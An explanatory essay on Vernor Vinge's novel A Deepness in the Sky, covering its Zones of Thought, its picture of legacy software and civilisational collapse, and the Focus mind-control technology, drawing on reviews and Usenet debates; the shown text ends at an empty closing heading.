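# Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky: a future without a singularity

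## What is the novel about, and why does it contain no superhuman AI?

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is a science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000. It won the Hugo Award, the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and the Prometheus Award. It is the second of three novels set in the same imaginary galaxy, but takes place long before the first, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The third is *The Children of the Sky* (2011). In the story, two human expeditions meet at a strange star thousands of years from now. These people have starships and very long lives, but no machine that can think as well as a person, and most of them have stopped expecting one.

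The absence of superhuman AI is surprising in a book by Vinge, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea of a technological singularity. This is the point at which people create or become minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect. After that, nobody can foresee events, because something cleverer than people is doing the inventing. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

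The idea creates a problem for novelists. If no human can foresee what vastly superior minds will do, no human can write a believable scene with one in it or describe the society it runs. And if such minds are only decades away, any realistic story set later than that ought to contain them. *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, traces the word in this sense to a 1983 piece for Omni magazine. Vinge was already complaining there that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later, in the NASA essay, he described writers of "hard" science fiction (the kind that tries to respect known science) running into "an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that galactic empires might once have seemed a matter for post-humans, but that now even interplanetary ones did.

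Vinge liked writing about interstellar empires. In an interview with Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), he said that his taste for hard science fiction conflicted with his taste for stories of enormous sweep, and he named two ways to resolve the conflict. One is a disaster that sets technology back to a level a writer can describe. The other, used in both *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, is what he called "a very tunable restriction on progress".

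### The Zones of Thought

Vinge made the restriction part of the galaxy's physics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the Milky Way has four concentric regions, the Zones of Thought, and minds and machines work better the further they are from the centre.

- The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic core. Human-level intelligence cannot exist there, so a crew that strays in becomes too stupid to steer the ship out again.
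- The Slow Zone comes next, and Earth lies inside it. A mind can be as clever as a human and no cleverer, computers stay limited, and nothing travels faster than light.
- The Beyond permits true AI, antigravity and faster-than-light travel, and innumerable civilisations live there.
- The Transcend, at the outer edge, is home to intelligences so far above the human level that people in the lower Zones regard them as gods.

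Accounts differ on how intelligent a machine in the Beyond can be. John Clute and David Langford, in SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, say it can be superhuman, while the novelist and critic Jo Walton (2011), in *A Finite Future*, puts the limit at human level. The difference doesn't affect *A Deepness in the Sky*, because the whole book takes place in the Slow Zone.

The novel has no superhuman AI because the laws of nature make it impossible in the Slow Zone, where the characters live, not because anyone banned it or gave up too early. Under the same laws, superhuman minds built long ago by an older species could not enter the Slow Zone and remain superhuman. In an interview with Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Vinge explained that such beings would "either die or have to suspend operations or become dumber".

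He also told the interviewer that this was a spoiler. The characters don't know that the Zones exist, and neither does a reader who hasn't read *A Fire Upon the Deep*. From inside the Slow Zone, a law of physics against thinking machines looks exactly like a very hard engineering problem that nobody has solved. A newcomer therefore reads about a civilisation that tried for thousands of years and failed, while someone who knows the earlier book understands that success was impossible in that part of space and that they would have had a chance further out.

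Clute and Langford place the action right next to the border with the Beyond, and describe the effect as a dramatic irony in which "the reader knows what the protagonists of the tale will never discover". Clute had put it more strongly in a review soon after publication, calling the novel the most extended example of dramatic irony ever published. Walton, in an earlier review for Reactor, called the book a tragedy that would not be one if it existed alone. (She has no patience with the singularity itself, which she considers a non-problem, but she grants that Vinge's efforts to avoid it produced a brilliant setting.)

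The Zones let Vinge leave superhuman AI out of the novel. They aren't a reason to expect AI to fail on the real Earth, because no one has any evidence that physics works this way. A reason that could apply to our world has to come from what the characters can observe for themselves.

### The story at the OnOff star

Vinge told Prometheus that the main action happens around 8,000 years from now. Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* implies a rougher figure of about 10,000 years, since it puts *A Fire Upon the Deep* 40,000 years ahead and this novel about 30,000 years before that. The opening chapters, which the publisher put online in *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), fit Vinge's figure better. In them, humans have watched the star for as long as they have been in space, and its rhythm has barely drifted in 8,000 years.

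The star is called OnOff because it goes almost completely dark for 215 years out of every 250. It has one planet, where even the air freezes during the dark, and four asteroids of solid diamond that nobody can explain. The natives, whom the humans call Spiders, sleep through the dark in underground shelters, or "deepnesses", and wake when the star relights. They are only the third nonhuman intelligence humans have found. They have recently rediscovered radio, and the system is so barren that they can hardly have evolved there, so the visitors suppose that their ancestors came from the stars. Whatever those ancestors left behind might be worth more than anything humans have ever traded.

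Two fleets come for it. The Qeng Ho are interstellar traders who broadcast technical knowledge to everyone in range, partly because civilised planets make better customers. The Emergents are an authoritarian people who recently recovered from a dark age with help from those broadcasts. At a banquet before the trouble starts, Ezr Vinh, a nineteen-year-old apprentice trader, sits next to the linguist Trixia Bonsol, whom he hopes to marry. She listens to the Emergents' turns of speech, looks at paintings that show every blade of grass, and concludes that their hosts are used to owning people. Ezr objects that technical people make poor slaves, because things stop working without their willing cooperation. A toast by the Emergent leader, Tomas Nau, to "a greater focus in the future" turns out to have a double meaning.

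The Emergents have a technology, Focus, that overcomes Ezr's objection by fixing a person's whole attention on one speciality. They infect the Qeng Ho with an engineered disease and attack as it takes hold. They win, but both fleets suffer so much damage that neither side can leave. The starships can only be repaired with industry that the Spiders have not built yet. So the survivors hide above the planet and wait, taking turns in suspended animation, while the star relights and the Spiders advance over several decades from primitive radio to nuclear weapons.

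Nau rules the combined fleet. Anne Reynolt, the Emergent director who manages the Focused, turns Trixia into a translator of the Spiders' language. The Emergents then use Trixia to control Ezr, who goes to work as their go-between with his own people after Reynolt promises him that the process is reversible (Brown, 2017, *Science Fiction with Something for Everyone*).

Among the prisoners is an elderly blowhard named Pham Trinli, whom Ezr takes for a failure. He is really Pham Nuwen, the legendary figure who made the Qeng Ho what they are. The fleet's captain had found him, old and broken, on a planet along the way and talked him into joining the expedition. Pham grew up in a medieval society, reached the limit of human technology and has always wanted more. His great ambition was an interstellar empire that would stop human civilisations from collapsing, as they all eventually do. He plots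 against Nau, using secrets hidden deep in the Qeng Ho's ancient software, but he also comes to admire Focus, which seems to be the tool his empire always lacked. Ezr joins the plot but will not accept an empire built on Focus, and Pham finally concedes that it would do too much harm.

On the planet, the inventor Sherkaner Underhill wants to free his species from the cycle of sleep, first with nuclear power and then by leaving for space, where he hopes to find the deepness in the sky of the title. These chapters feel oddly cosy for a book about giant spiders because, as Vinge explained to Prometheus, one of the human characters wrote them. Focused translators have been making the Spiders sound like people. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011), Walton adds that she didn't discover until the end of her first reading that Trixia has been in secret contact with the Spiders all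 along.

Nau's side tries to start a nuclear war on the planet in order to seize what remains. Pham and Ezr's revolt and a small group of Spiders, who have been working on the Focused translators for years, defeat the Emergent leadership between them. Trade begins. Pham resolves to free the Focused on the Emergents' home worlds and after that to find out where the OnOff star came from. He guesses that the great powers of the galaxy must live towards its bright, crowded core. That is the way to the Unthinking Depths. (He does reach the Beyond in the end, but as a casualty: in *A Fire Upon the Deep* one of the Transcend's godlike intelligences reconstructs him from the wreck of a ship.)

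### The Failed Dreams

The characters use the name "Failed Dreams" for technologies that earlier ages expected but never got. True AI heads the list, and Walton's reviews add faster-than-light travel, nanotechnology and really good life extension, which "kept receding" as people chased them. Some of these failures are only relative, since medicine has stretched human life to about five hundred years, ramscoop ships reach a fair fraction of the speed of light, and travellers can sleep for decades without ageing. Progress slowed so much that it became worth crossing space for a small improvement in any field, but it never stopped everywhere at once.

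Most people in the book have accepted this and want to earn a profit, raise children and understand the new aliens. Walton points out that it is unusual to write about whole societies, rather than a single disappointed character, whose hopes failed long ago. Pham is the exception among the humans. Alex Groce, a software engineering researcher, therefore sees the missing AI as more than background. In Groce's reading, it is "a sorrow and a threat to human potential" and tempts Pham towards a monstrous substitute.

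The Spiders are in the middle of a technological explosion like Earth's in the twentieth century, and they have not yet learned to expect that it will end. When they find antigravity, they accept it. When they make contact with the Focused, they take them for artificial intelligences in revolt against their makers. The guess is sensible, since the Spiders have not spent several thousand years failing to build an artificial intelligence, as humans have. Ezr is a keen student of the "Dawn Age" on Old Earth, which includes our own time, and he sees it as an age of unequalled dreams and naivety.

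Vinge told Salon in 1999 that A Deepness in the Sky was a look at the universe as it would be if "the technological optimists are not right". He was one of those optimists, so he was imagining in detail the case in which he was wrong. He also called it "the sort of universe that I think most people believe in right now", one where computers keep getting smarter up to some level, but there are always things beyond it that they cannot do. He said this limit exists because very large software problems cannot be solved, and he did not mention the Zones. He also regarded the complexity of software as the main obstacle to intelligent machines in real life.

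There are thus two explanations for the missing AI. Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know the one based on physics, while the characters, and readers who start with this book, see only programs that nobody can fully understand. The second explanation is the one that could be true of Earth, and Vinge applied the Failed Dreams to the present as well. He told Prometheus that if the singularity does not happen, people in about seventy years will very likely regard the "hotshot things" that technophiles of 1999 were promising as failed dreams too.

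## What happens to software and to civilisations when progress stops?

Pham Nuwen grew up in a castle on Canberra, a colony world that had lost its technology. The crushed wrecks of machines from the colony's great days lay ten metres down in the castle's rubbish heap. When he goes to space and learns to program, the local network of his starship, the *Reprise*, reminds him of that heap, except that everything in the network still works. It holds programs written five thousand years earlier, before anyone had left Earth. Programmers are fond of this scene, which Kartik Agaram posted online in 2014 as *Software archeology in a mature programming environment*.

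The old programs survive because newer ones depend on them. Every interface the crew uses relies on many layers of supporting code, some of it written for very different situations. When the old assumptions don't fit the new use, people can die. Misused ancient programs cause the most common accidents in spaceflight.

Pham proposes rewriting everything. Sura, an older crewmate who has spent four days on a fault in the coldsleep system, replies that others have done it, but her colleague Bret corrects her, saying that they have only tried. The fleet's system code is so large that Pham and a thousand friends would need about a century to reproduce even its top levels. By then the new code would have its own inconsistencies, and it still wouldn't work with all the old applications a crew might need.

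Sura calls this a "mature programming environment". It arises when hardware has reached its final limit and programmers have had several more centuries to write code, leaving "far more significant code than can be rationalized". The best anyone can do is understand the overall layering and know how to search for a tool that might help, which is the work of a programmer-archaeologist.

Sura is doing that work as she talks. The ship is running low on the fluid that cools the crew's sleeping coffins, and Canberra had none to sell. She wants to move the coffins near the aft hull, where they can radiate their heat away directly, but the ship isn't set up for that. In the archives she finds a temperature control package that people hacked together for a similar problem five hundred years earlier, after a war at Torma. She calls it precisely what the ship needs. "Almost precisely," someone replies,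 and Groce finishes the joke, "with minor revisions". The joke is slightly alarming because a poor fit between old code and a new use causes the accidents.

### A clock that starts in 1970

The Qeng Ho measure time in seconds, because days and years mean little to people who travel between planets. Their timekeeping software makes very complicated corrections for different frames of reference, but underneath is a small program that runs a counter. The counter starts at second zero of one of the first computer operating systems, though at first glance it seems to start about fifteen million seconds earlier, when a human first stood on the Moon. Vinge doesn't name the system, but it is plainly Unix, whose clock counts from midnight UTC on 1 January 1970.

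The Planetary Society's *Apollo 11* puts Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon at 02:56:15 UTC on 21 July 1969, which is 14,159,025 seconds, or nearly 164 days, before the start of 1970. Vinge's round number for this gap is nearly ten days too long, but his example still works. A whole civilisation could believe that its calendar commemorates the Moon landing, and only someone who read the code would find out that it counts from a date some programmers chose for convenience.

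Real programmers were using the archaeology metaphor soon after the novel came out. Salon's *Prowling the ruins of ancient software* (2003) describes a 2001 workshop on how to understand a million lines of unfamiliar code. One of its hosts, Dave Thomas, complained that colleges teach students to write code but hardly ever to read it, although reading takes up most of a programmer's time. But the people in the article mostly worry that old software is disappearing, which is the opposite of Pham's problem. Grady Booch of IBM imagined archaeologists a thousand years from now finding a great store of digital art and being unable to open the files.

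The Qeng Ho escape that fate because their old code never stops running. 0xDECAFBAD's blog post *Ancient software and programmer-archaeologists* attributes this to commercial pragmatism: traders need systems that stay reliable over light-years and centuries, so each shift of programmers maintains what it inherits.

### Brooks's argument, taken further

In Groce's reading, the plot depends on a famous essay about software, *No Silver Bullet*, being right "with a vengeance". In it, Brooks (1987) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in programmers' productivity, or in the reliability or simplicity of software, within ten years.

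Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as a clumsy programming language or a slow machine. Essential difficulties come from specifying, designing and testing the interlocking concepts that make up the program, whatever the language. Better tools help only with the accidental part. High-level languages had raised productivity at least fivefold, but gains like that run out. If half of the remaining work is accidental, a perfect tool can only double a programmer's output. A tenfold gain would require nine-tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that it was.

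He gave four reasons why the essential part is so hard:

- Complexity: hardly any two parts of a program are alike, so a bigger program contains more different parts, and they interact.
- Conformity: software has to fit institutions and other systems that people designed in arbitrary ways, and no redesign of the software alone can remove that burden.
- Change: users keep finding new purposes for a successful program, and it outlives the machine it first ran on.
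- Invisibility: software has no natural shape in space, so programmers have nothing as useful as an architect's floor plan.

Bret's case against rewriting the fleet's code is largely the second of these, and the little counter is an extreme case of the third. But Brooks's argument doesn't fully support the novel's premise. He was writing about the speed of improvement and expected steady, disciplined work to deliver the tenfold gain eventually, whereas in Vinge's future the steady gains stop too.

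Vinge (2005) described how progress might stop in a talk at USENIX, a conference on computer systems, using this novel as his example of a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever". Hardware designers might run out of ideas. Or software might become too complex for programmers to manage, so that huge projects fail, research in physics and materials science flounders, and hardware stops improving as a result. He offered a mock law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Each doubling of computer power then adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so making a computer a thousand times more powerful adds only about ten times that amount. He thought some programmers might be relieved to finally have time to do things properly. He expected them to end up choosing between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel.

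Groce suspects that true AI was the only silver bullet Vinge found plausible. Brooks didn't think AI would be one, because he thought the hard part of software was deciding what to say, though he was writing long before AI could write code.

### How Pham turns the localizers against the Emergents

Brooks also noted that complex programs contain states nobody has pictured, which become security trapdoors. Pham's revolt depends on trapdoors that he knows about and the Emergents can't find.

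They are in the localizers. *Early work towards Vingean localizers* (Finney, 2002) described these as small independent sensors that form a network with any others nearby. In *Sensor Network Technology in Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, the computer scientist John Regehr collected the specifications scattered through the book. A localizer is a black speck about 1 mm long and 0.4 mm wide. It has roughly the computing power of a present-day PC, sees in every direction, and senses temperature, pressure and vibration. It works out its position by timing radio signals to its neighbours. Weak microwave pulses, ideally about ten a second, power it, and without them it stops working within minutes.

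Any police state would be delighted to have localizers, and Pham, disguised as the foolish old Trinli, gets the Emergents dependent on them. Their specialists spend years trying to establish whether they can trust the localizers' software, but the code is too big and complicated for them. The devices supply their own technical manuals on request, but there are at least three versions, and some leave out some of what the devices can do. Millions of localizers end up spread across four hundred metres of the Emergents' living space.

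The localizers can also put signals into nearby computers and into human nerves. A pair of them gives Pham a private display through his optic nerve, and he can control the network by thought. They can even jam a switch by slowly building up grit beside it. Leitl (2002), answering Finney on a mailing list, recalled that Pham had installed the back door himself when he commissioned the batch. Hardly anyone else remembers these features, and coldsleep has kept Pham alive long enough to use them. The Emergents were reasonable to study the localizers for years, but in a mature programming environment someone who was there at the start can know more than everyone reading the code.

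### The fall of Namqem

Societies in the novel, much like its software, accumulate additions until no one can repair them. Falls like Canberra's are routine. In the opening chapters, Vinge describes the Qeng Ho as having "culled the golden ages of a hundred civilizations", and an Emergent cheerfully says that the best time to exploit a people is before they have rebuilt their technology. In *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, the programmer Hal Finney (1999) called all this "a depressingly limited future", noting that Earth had wiped itself out four times and needed settlers from elsewhere.

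Of the collapses, Vinge explained Namqem's most fully. He told Prometheus that he wanted to show how things could go wrong for reasonable people. Namqem's people are highly educated, they have thousands of years of other societies' history to learn from, and hundreds of millions of them understand why free trade works. No invader or natural disaster strikes them.

The civilisations get into trouble by continually optimising how they use resources, for example by holding smaller stocks and having supplies arrive just in time. Each improvement makes them richer but leaves less slack, so a small breakdown can do more damage. They know the danger but continue, hoping to find a way out. Meanwhile, interest groups use their freedom to win special rules for themselves, as guilds once did, which makes the society less able to adapt. Eventually it has almost no flexibility left and collapses in a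 way that Vinge called "almost predictable".

Vinge credited the point about interest groups to an economist whose name he couldn't remember, a Norwegian or Swede at the University of Chicago. He almost certainly meant Mancur Olson, an American from North Dakota who taught at the University of Maryland. According to Econlib, Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable countries accumulate lobbies. Steel producers, for example, win limits on imports, which raises prices for everyone who uses steel. Other industries copy them, and growth slows. War or occupation can destroy the lobbies, and Olson used this to explain the rapid growth of Germany and Japan after 1945. This would suit Vinge's cycle, since a civilisation's fall would remove the lobbies that slow growth. But Olson also thought that free trade weakens cartels, and Namqem ossifies even though its people appreciate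 free trade.

The Qeng Ho arrive in time to help. Vinge thought it plausible that Pham saved a few billion lives, though some characters later say things would have gone about as well without him. Vinge saw a worse difficulty in that restoring Namqem perfectly would only have put its people back on course for the same disaster. This helps explain why Pham wants to end the cycle altogether, and why Focus will tempt him.

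Surveillance can also make a society fail. In the 2005 talk, Vinge presented this as a scenario called "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement" and said he had "waved [his] hands at" the idea in this novel. Regehr describes how cheap sensors let a government watch everyone, after which the government becomes a police state and the society collapses or worse. Regehr accepts the warning but doubts that this danger is more serious than several others facing humanity. In the talk, Vinge assumed that a workable version would need "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software. The novel's civilisations can achieve ubiquitous surveillance without endless progress because localizers are within their reach, and once the technology exists, it can tempt every later government.

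### Are the collapses believable?

In a reply to Finney's review, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) could accept that complexity would prevent AI, but he found the collapses harder to accept. They are much worse than the fall of Rome, often leaving a whole system for outsiders to resettle, and he wasn't sure that even nuclear war could cause such a collapse.

Hanson also checked the novel's numbers. Ships from 300 star systems travel 100 to 1,000 years to one great meeting, and perhaps a third of those systems will have fallen by the time their ships get home. If the risk is the same every year, an average civilisation lasts about two and a half times as long as the round trip, or 500 to 5,000 years. Hanson calculated that even with a 500-year lifetime, growth at the rate of the 1990s would typically multiply a system's population by 1,000 before its fall, and its economy would grow ten-billion-fold.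 Yet no system in the book has more than billions of people, and nobody dismantles the asteroids for raw materials.

Wei Dai (1999), a computer engineer, answered that perhaps no stable form of society is possible in the Slow Zone, and governments know it, so they put off collapse by holding back growth and dangerous research. Dai added that the novel contains biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Hanson then asked why people couldn't divide a solar system into thousands of loosely connected places, when loose connections between the stars seem to do no harm.

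Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), later known for his warnings about AI, replied that places close enough to communicate easily are also close enough to compete. More efficient and more shortsighted forms of organisation win, and they use up the slack. A plague would also cross a solar system before anyone could impose a quarantine. The Qeng Ho last because their crews are small and centuries of travel keep them apart. In Vinge's own account of Namqem, seven months later, efficiency also used up the slack. This explanation answers Hanson's question about loose connections fairly well, but it doesn't explain the missing growth. Something like Dai's cautious governments would be needed to explain that, but in Vinge's account people push their limits deliberately.

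### The Wheel of Time

Vinge was not sure whether he believed in the cycle. He told Prometheus that it was partly a narrative tool and that he prayed it wasn't true. He thought that people stuck on Earth with the technology of the cartoon *The Jetsons* could have a very pleasant life if they made good choices, but he doubted that it could last indefinitely. He thought there would eventually be crashes, some from natural causes, and that people in a "steady-state" utopia would have nowhere else to move to. He thought tyrannies were hard to sustain too. He expected people to recover quite fast from a crash, provided it didn't kill everyone.

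Just over seven years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) turned this into a conditional forecast. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe, but he sketched three futures without it. One is a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. In the "Golden Age", population gently declines, everyone becomes well off, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. In the "Wheel of Time", even the best planning fails sooner or later, a huge disaster destroys or weakens civilisation, and people rebuild until the next one. Vinge found the Wheel much more plausible than the Golden Age. *A Deepness in the Sky* was one of the few works he could cite for it. He noted that archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" are the people who stay important longest in the novel.

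Vinge admitted that nobody knows how deep such falls would be or how long they would last, because humanity has only one history to study. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements in space, which over time might produce thousands of separate human histories. Their inhabitants could share their experience by radio and learn which risks are deadly. In the novel, the people of Namqem had such a record to study, but their civilisation still collapsed.

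## What is Focus, and why do the Emergents enslave minds instead of building AI?

The Emergents can't build true AI any more than the Qeng Ho can, so they use a disease called mindrot instead. It first appeared as a plague on their home world, and they are still so afraid of contagion that they swear with words like "pus" and "pestilence". In time they tamed the virus and learned to control the brains it infected.

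The Emergents Focus somebody by first infecting them with the tamed strain. A technician then puts them in a device like an MRI scanner, whose magnetic fields act on certain molecules in the brain. Wherever the technician aims, the virus releases substances that change how that part of the brain works. The person ends up obsessed with a single speciality and indifferent to everything else. Muir (1999) observed in *Vinge's Focus Virus (was "A Deepness in the Sky")* that it is easy to add a second obsession with obedience. His post started a long argument on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in the month the novel came out.

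According to Hoffmann's *Vintage Autistic Book Party, Episode 2* (2013), a Focused person needs frequent retuning to prevent psychosis, even with a kind owner. Technicians can reverse Focus, but the patient may lose memories, suffer personality damage or die. Some people can't be Focused at all. Elisabeth Carey, another of the Usenet debaters, noted that a large share of the Qeng Ho fall ill and then clear the virus completely. The Emergents had met such people before, but never so many in one population.

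### People as components

Human brains can do many things that nobody in the Slow Zone can program a computer to do. But people make poor components because they get bored and have other plans, and Focus removes both problems. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Deepness in the Sky* describes Focus as a substitute for the powerful computing that is impossible in the Slow Zone. It reminded Brown of a photograph of a roomful of women with adding machines at Los Alamos, who together formed a kind of human computer. On Usenet, Damien Neil suspected that Vinge wanted computers that behave as they do in television science fiction, and had found a believable way to get them.

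The Focused do much of the Emergents' skilled work. They translate the Spiders' language, do physics research, and monitor security systems. A team of them, with a manager, pilots a ship. Some of the work is creative. Ali Lin, whose daughter Qiwi is one of the main Qeng Ho characters, designs a park for Tomas Nau. When Pham wrecks it, Lin begins to imagine a new kind of garden for very low gravity and doesn't seem to notice the deadly disaster around him. Qiwi can get his attention only by saying something useful about gardening at the right moment.

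*LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the Focused to large language models. Both translate, write programs and analyse data on request, and one of the novel's characters calls the Focused "analytical engines". The post also attributes some of the models' faults, such as hallucination, to the Focused, but cites no scenes to show it. The two are most alike in how people use them, which is to set a task and get back skilled work without giving them any say in its purpose.

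Most of the Focused neglect food and washing unless a keeper steps in. They also make bad managers, because managing means caring about several things at once. Their director, Anne Reynolt, is the exception. She is Focused herself, and she runs the Emergents' system better than anyone else could. She had led a fifteen-year war against the Emergents when they were conquering another world, Frenk, and they enslaved her when she lost. Laura Burchard recalled that they had meant to make Reynolt a sexual slave until Nau's uncle wondered whether they could Focus her on something more demanding.

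### A state built on Focus

The Emergents hold three planets this way. A very small class called Podmasters rules the Emergents, and only two, Nau and his sadistic deputy Ritser Brughel, are on the expedition. Below them are ordinary Emergents, such as the technician Trud Silipan, who tend the Focused and carry out orders. Vinge told Prometheus that Silipan speaks for about a page on how people who buy and sell are the lowest form of life in any society. Vinge, a libertarian, described this as libertarian content "in a dark and contrarian way", since Emergent society is the opposite of everything he favoured.

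Some readers found the politics heavy-handed. In the comments on *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Henry Farrell objected to what he saw as a repeated suggestion that redistributive liberalism inevitably ends in a society like Nau's. Another reader found it implausible that an aristocrat who lives off slaves would talk sincerely about the collective good. The second objection is weak because, as a third reader pointed out, the rulers of eastern Europe praised the collective while keeping country retreats with permanent servants. Kara.Reviews also notes that Nau, who learned from birth to be ruthless, doesn't think of himself as evil. The novel can't settle whether liberalism leads to such a society, because the society is invented.

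A practical weakness of Focus is that it discourages people from acquiring the expertise the Emergents depend on. People usually study for years and become experts before they are Focused, so education makes them more worth enslaving. EdLincoln, on Usenet, asked why anyone in such a society would go to college. The Emergents also despise trade, but during the long wait above the Spiders' planet, the Qeng Ho start an underground market that slowly wears down the discipline of the Emergents who use it.

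### Why the masters miss what matters

Focused watchers are excellent at looking for what their masters specify. Muir imagined one staring at a bank of screens for sixteen hours a day, every day for a year. Matthew Hunter replied that nobody would ever smuggle a penknife past such a guard, but anyone with a little creativity could get around it. Pham uses the localizers to get around the Emergents' watchers.

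Reynolt comes closest to stopping Pham. She works out that somebody is interfering with the Focused, and she advises Nau to shut Pham down. When Nau refuses, she shrugs. An ordinary security chief might have argued, or at least worried about what would happen if Nau was wrong, but Focus has made Reynolt a superb investigator who doesn't care whether Nau listens.

Reynolt is right about the interference, but much of it comes from the Spiders. The Emergents know the planet only through their translators, and hardly anybody else can judge the translations. When Reynolt complains about the quality of the translations, Ezr explains that the translators choose familiar human equivalents on purpose. Their freedom to choose also lets them make the Spiders seem harmless.

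Vinge hid the clues well. Early in their experiments with microwave links, Sherkaner Underhill's students notice that they seem to be hitting a second receiver. Later, a small signal from the translators leaks onto the Spiders' own network. Underhill becomes interested in steganography (hiding a message inside something innocent) and in a disreputable video technique called videomancy.

The best clue that Underhill is in secret contact with Trixia is a conversation she has with Ezr. He tells her that she is a human being and not a machine, and she ignores him. Ten or fifteen seconds later she looks up in surprise and asks, "Really? I'm not a machine?" The humans' base is about five light-seconds from the planet, so a message takes about ten seconds to get there and back. The surprise is Underhill's, because he shares the Spiders' mistaken belief that the Focused are machines.

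Vinge never fully explains how the Spiders managed this. Finney (2002), in *Explain the ending of Deepness*, complained that Focused people seem to lack the mental scope to keep secrets or join a conspiracy. Carey had already suggested a partial answer. The Emergents had never before Focused people on understanding outsiders, and then left them in contact with those outsiders for forty years with no effective supervision. Matt Austern doubted that the translators chose anything. They had to pay attention to everything from the planet, so the Spiders may have reprogrammed them through it. Austern's version better answers Finney's objection, because the translators wouldn't need to be conspirators. It also makes the Emergents' mistake worse, since they had made their translators obedient and then given someone else a way to instruct them.

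### Pham's temptation

Pham sees what Focus could do before he lets himself think about the harm it does. His dream of a lasting empire had already failed once, when Sura, his wife and old crewmate from the *Reprise*, turned against the plan and had him exiled. Focus seems to offer a way to build the empire despite opposition from people like her.

Focus appeals to Pham because it might let him stop civilisations like Namqem from falling. Messages between the stars take years, so nobody can govern an interstellar empire from its centre. Each system needs people who will keep to the same purpose for a lifetime and notice small failures before they spread. Ordinary people lose interest or change their minds, but Pham imagines "loving slaves" who would not.

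This might not work in practice, because an empire needs politicians and managers, and apart from Reynolt the Focused can't do those jobs. Somebody would have to direct them, and that person would in effect be a Podmaster. Zbaraschuk, replying to Muir, added that Focus depends on advanced scanners and so wouldn't survive a dark age. He expected it to become one more way for civilisations to collapse.

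But Pham gives up Focus because of what it does to people. Thomas Goodey, in a comment on Brown's review, picked out two decisive moments. In the first, Pham has the chance to kill Reynolt but learns who she used to be and can't do it. In the second, Ezr tells him that a better civilisation wouldn't justify Focus. Reynolt's history makes Ezr's argument hard to answer. She had led a cause of her own, much like Pham, and the Emergents turned her into a tool for the opposite cause. If Pham built his empire on Focus, he would be doing the same to others.

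### Would it be acceptable if people volunteered?

Muir thought Pham had given up too much. All the Focused in the novel are slaves, but Muir knew researchers, programmers and artists who would probably accept a year or two of Focus if they had a decent chance of recovering. He proposed spreading a vaccine first, so that nobody could be infected by force, and then using Focus carefully on volunteers who stayed unvaccinated. He suggested a legal limit of two years, a cooling-off period and a guardian for each volunteer. He asked how many 22-year-olds would refuse half a million dollars from Microsoft to spend two years debugging Windows, given a one per cent risk of madness or death. Wim Lewis pointed out that people already take dangerous jobs on Alaskan fishing boats.

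Muir also argued that any business or country with Focused engineers and researchers would quickly outcompete those without them, so the technology would spread whether people liked it or not.

This depends on how good the Focused are. Zbaraschuk argued that Focus lets people use all of their ability but doesn't add to it. Muir mostly agreed, but said that unbroken attention for a whole year would itself be superhuman. Mary Kuhner, who worked in genetics at the University of Washington and had been a strong tournament chess player in the 1980s, said that top players often lose because they get tired or distracted and miss something. Focus would prevent some of those mistakes, and she was willing to bet that it could make any grandmaster a contender for the world title. But it wouldn't supply the feel for the board that some people lack however hard they study. Her account supports Zbaraschuk,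 but it also shows that full use of an ordinary talent could be worth a great deal.

Focus would be less useful in research. Zbaraschuk noted that new ideas often come from mixing different fields, which the Focused never do, and that a Focused researcher can easily go down the wrong track. Kuhner thought the Focused would also be harder to correct, because obsession produces a powerful feeling of certainty. She reviewed grant applications and knew how hard it is to judge a scientist who insists that an idea will work. Muir proposed a supervisor who rejects bad plans and sends the Focused back to think again. That works when a plan is obviously monstrous, but the supervisor may not be able to tell when one is merely wrong. As Kuhner said, anyone who could reproduce the reasoning wouldn't need the Focused.

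It is also unclear how much labor Focus saves. Lydia Nickerson estimated that keeping the Focused healthy might take one ordinary person for each of them, and concluded that the system is efficient only where human life is given little value. Zbaraschuk thought one Focused worker could replace several others. The novel doesn't describe the Emergents' economy in enough detail to show which estimate is closer.

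Muir's two arguments also conflict. When Zbaraschuk warned that Focus would stifle new ideas, Muir answered that only a handful of people should be Focused at any time. But if Focus gives its users a decisive advantage, their rivals will have to copy them, and the number of Focused will grow. Keeping the number small would also limit much of the benefit. Hunter made both points and called a small number of Focused inherently unstable. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Walton described how Focus would spread: some people choose it to do better work, and then employers hire only people who will "voluntarily" do the same.

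Hunter's objection about consent is even harder to answer. A volunteer who has agreed to two years can't enforce that limit, because by the end they care only about the work. If asked whether they want to stop, they will say no and ask to be left alone to finish. Muir's guardians would have to overrule them, and keep doing so even when an employer was profiting from the delay.

Kuhner wondered whether a society that relied on Focus might become obsessed as a whole and neglect what it needs to survive, just as a Focused person neglects food. But then she thought of a counterexample, since the Blight, the tyrannical superhuman mind in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, is perfectly stable. The Emergents' history doesn't settle the question, because even Muir agreed that they hadn't used Focus long enough to discover how it fails in the long run.

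### Trixia's choice

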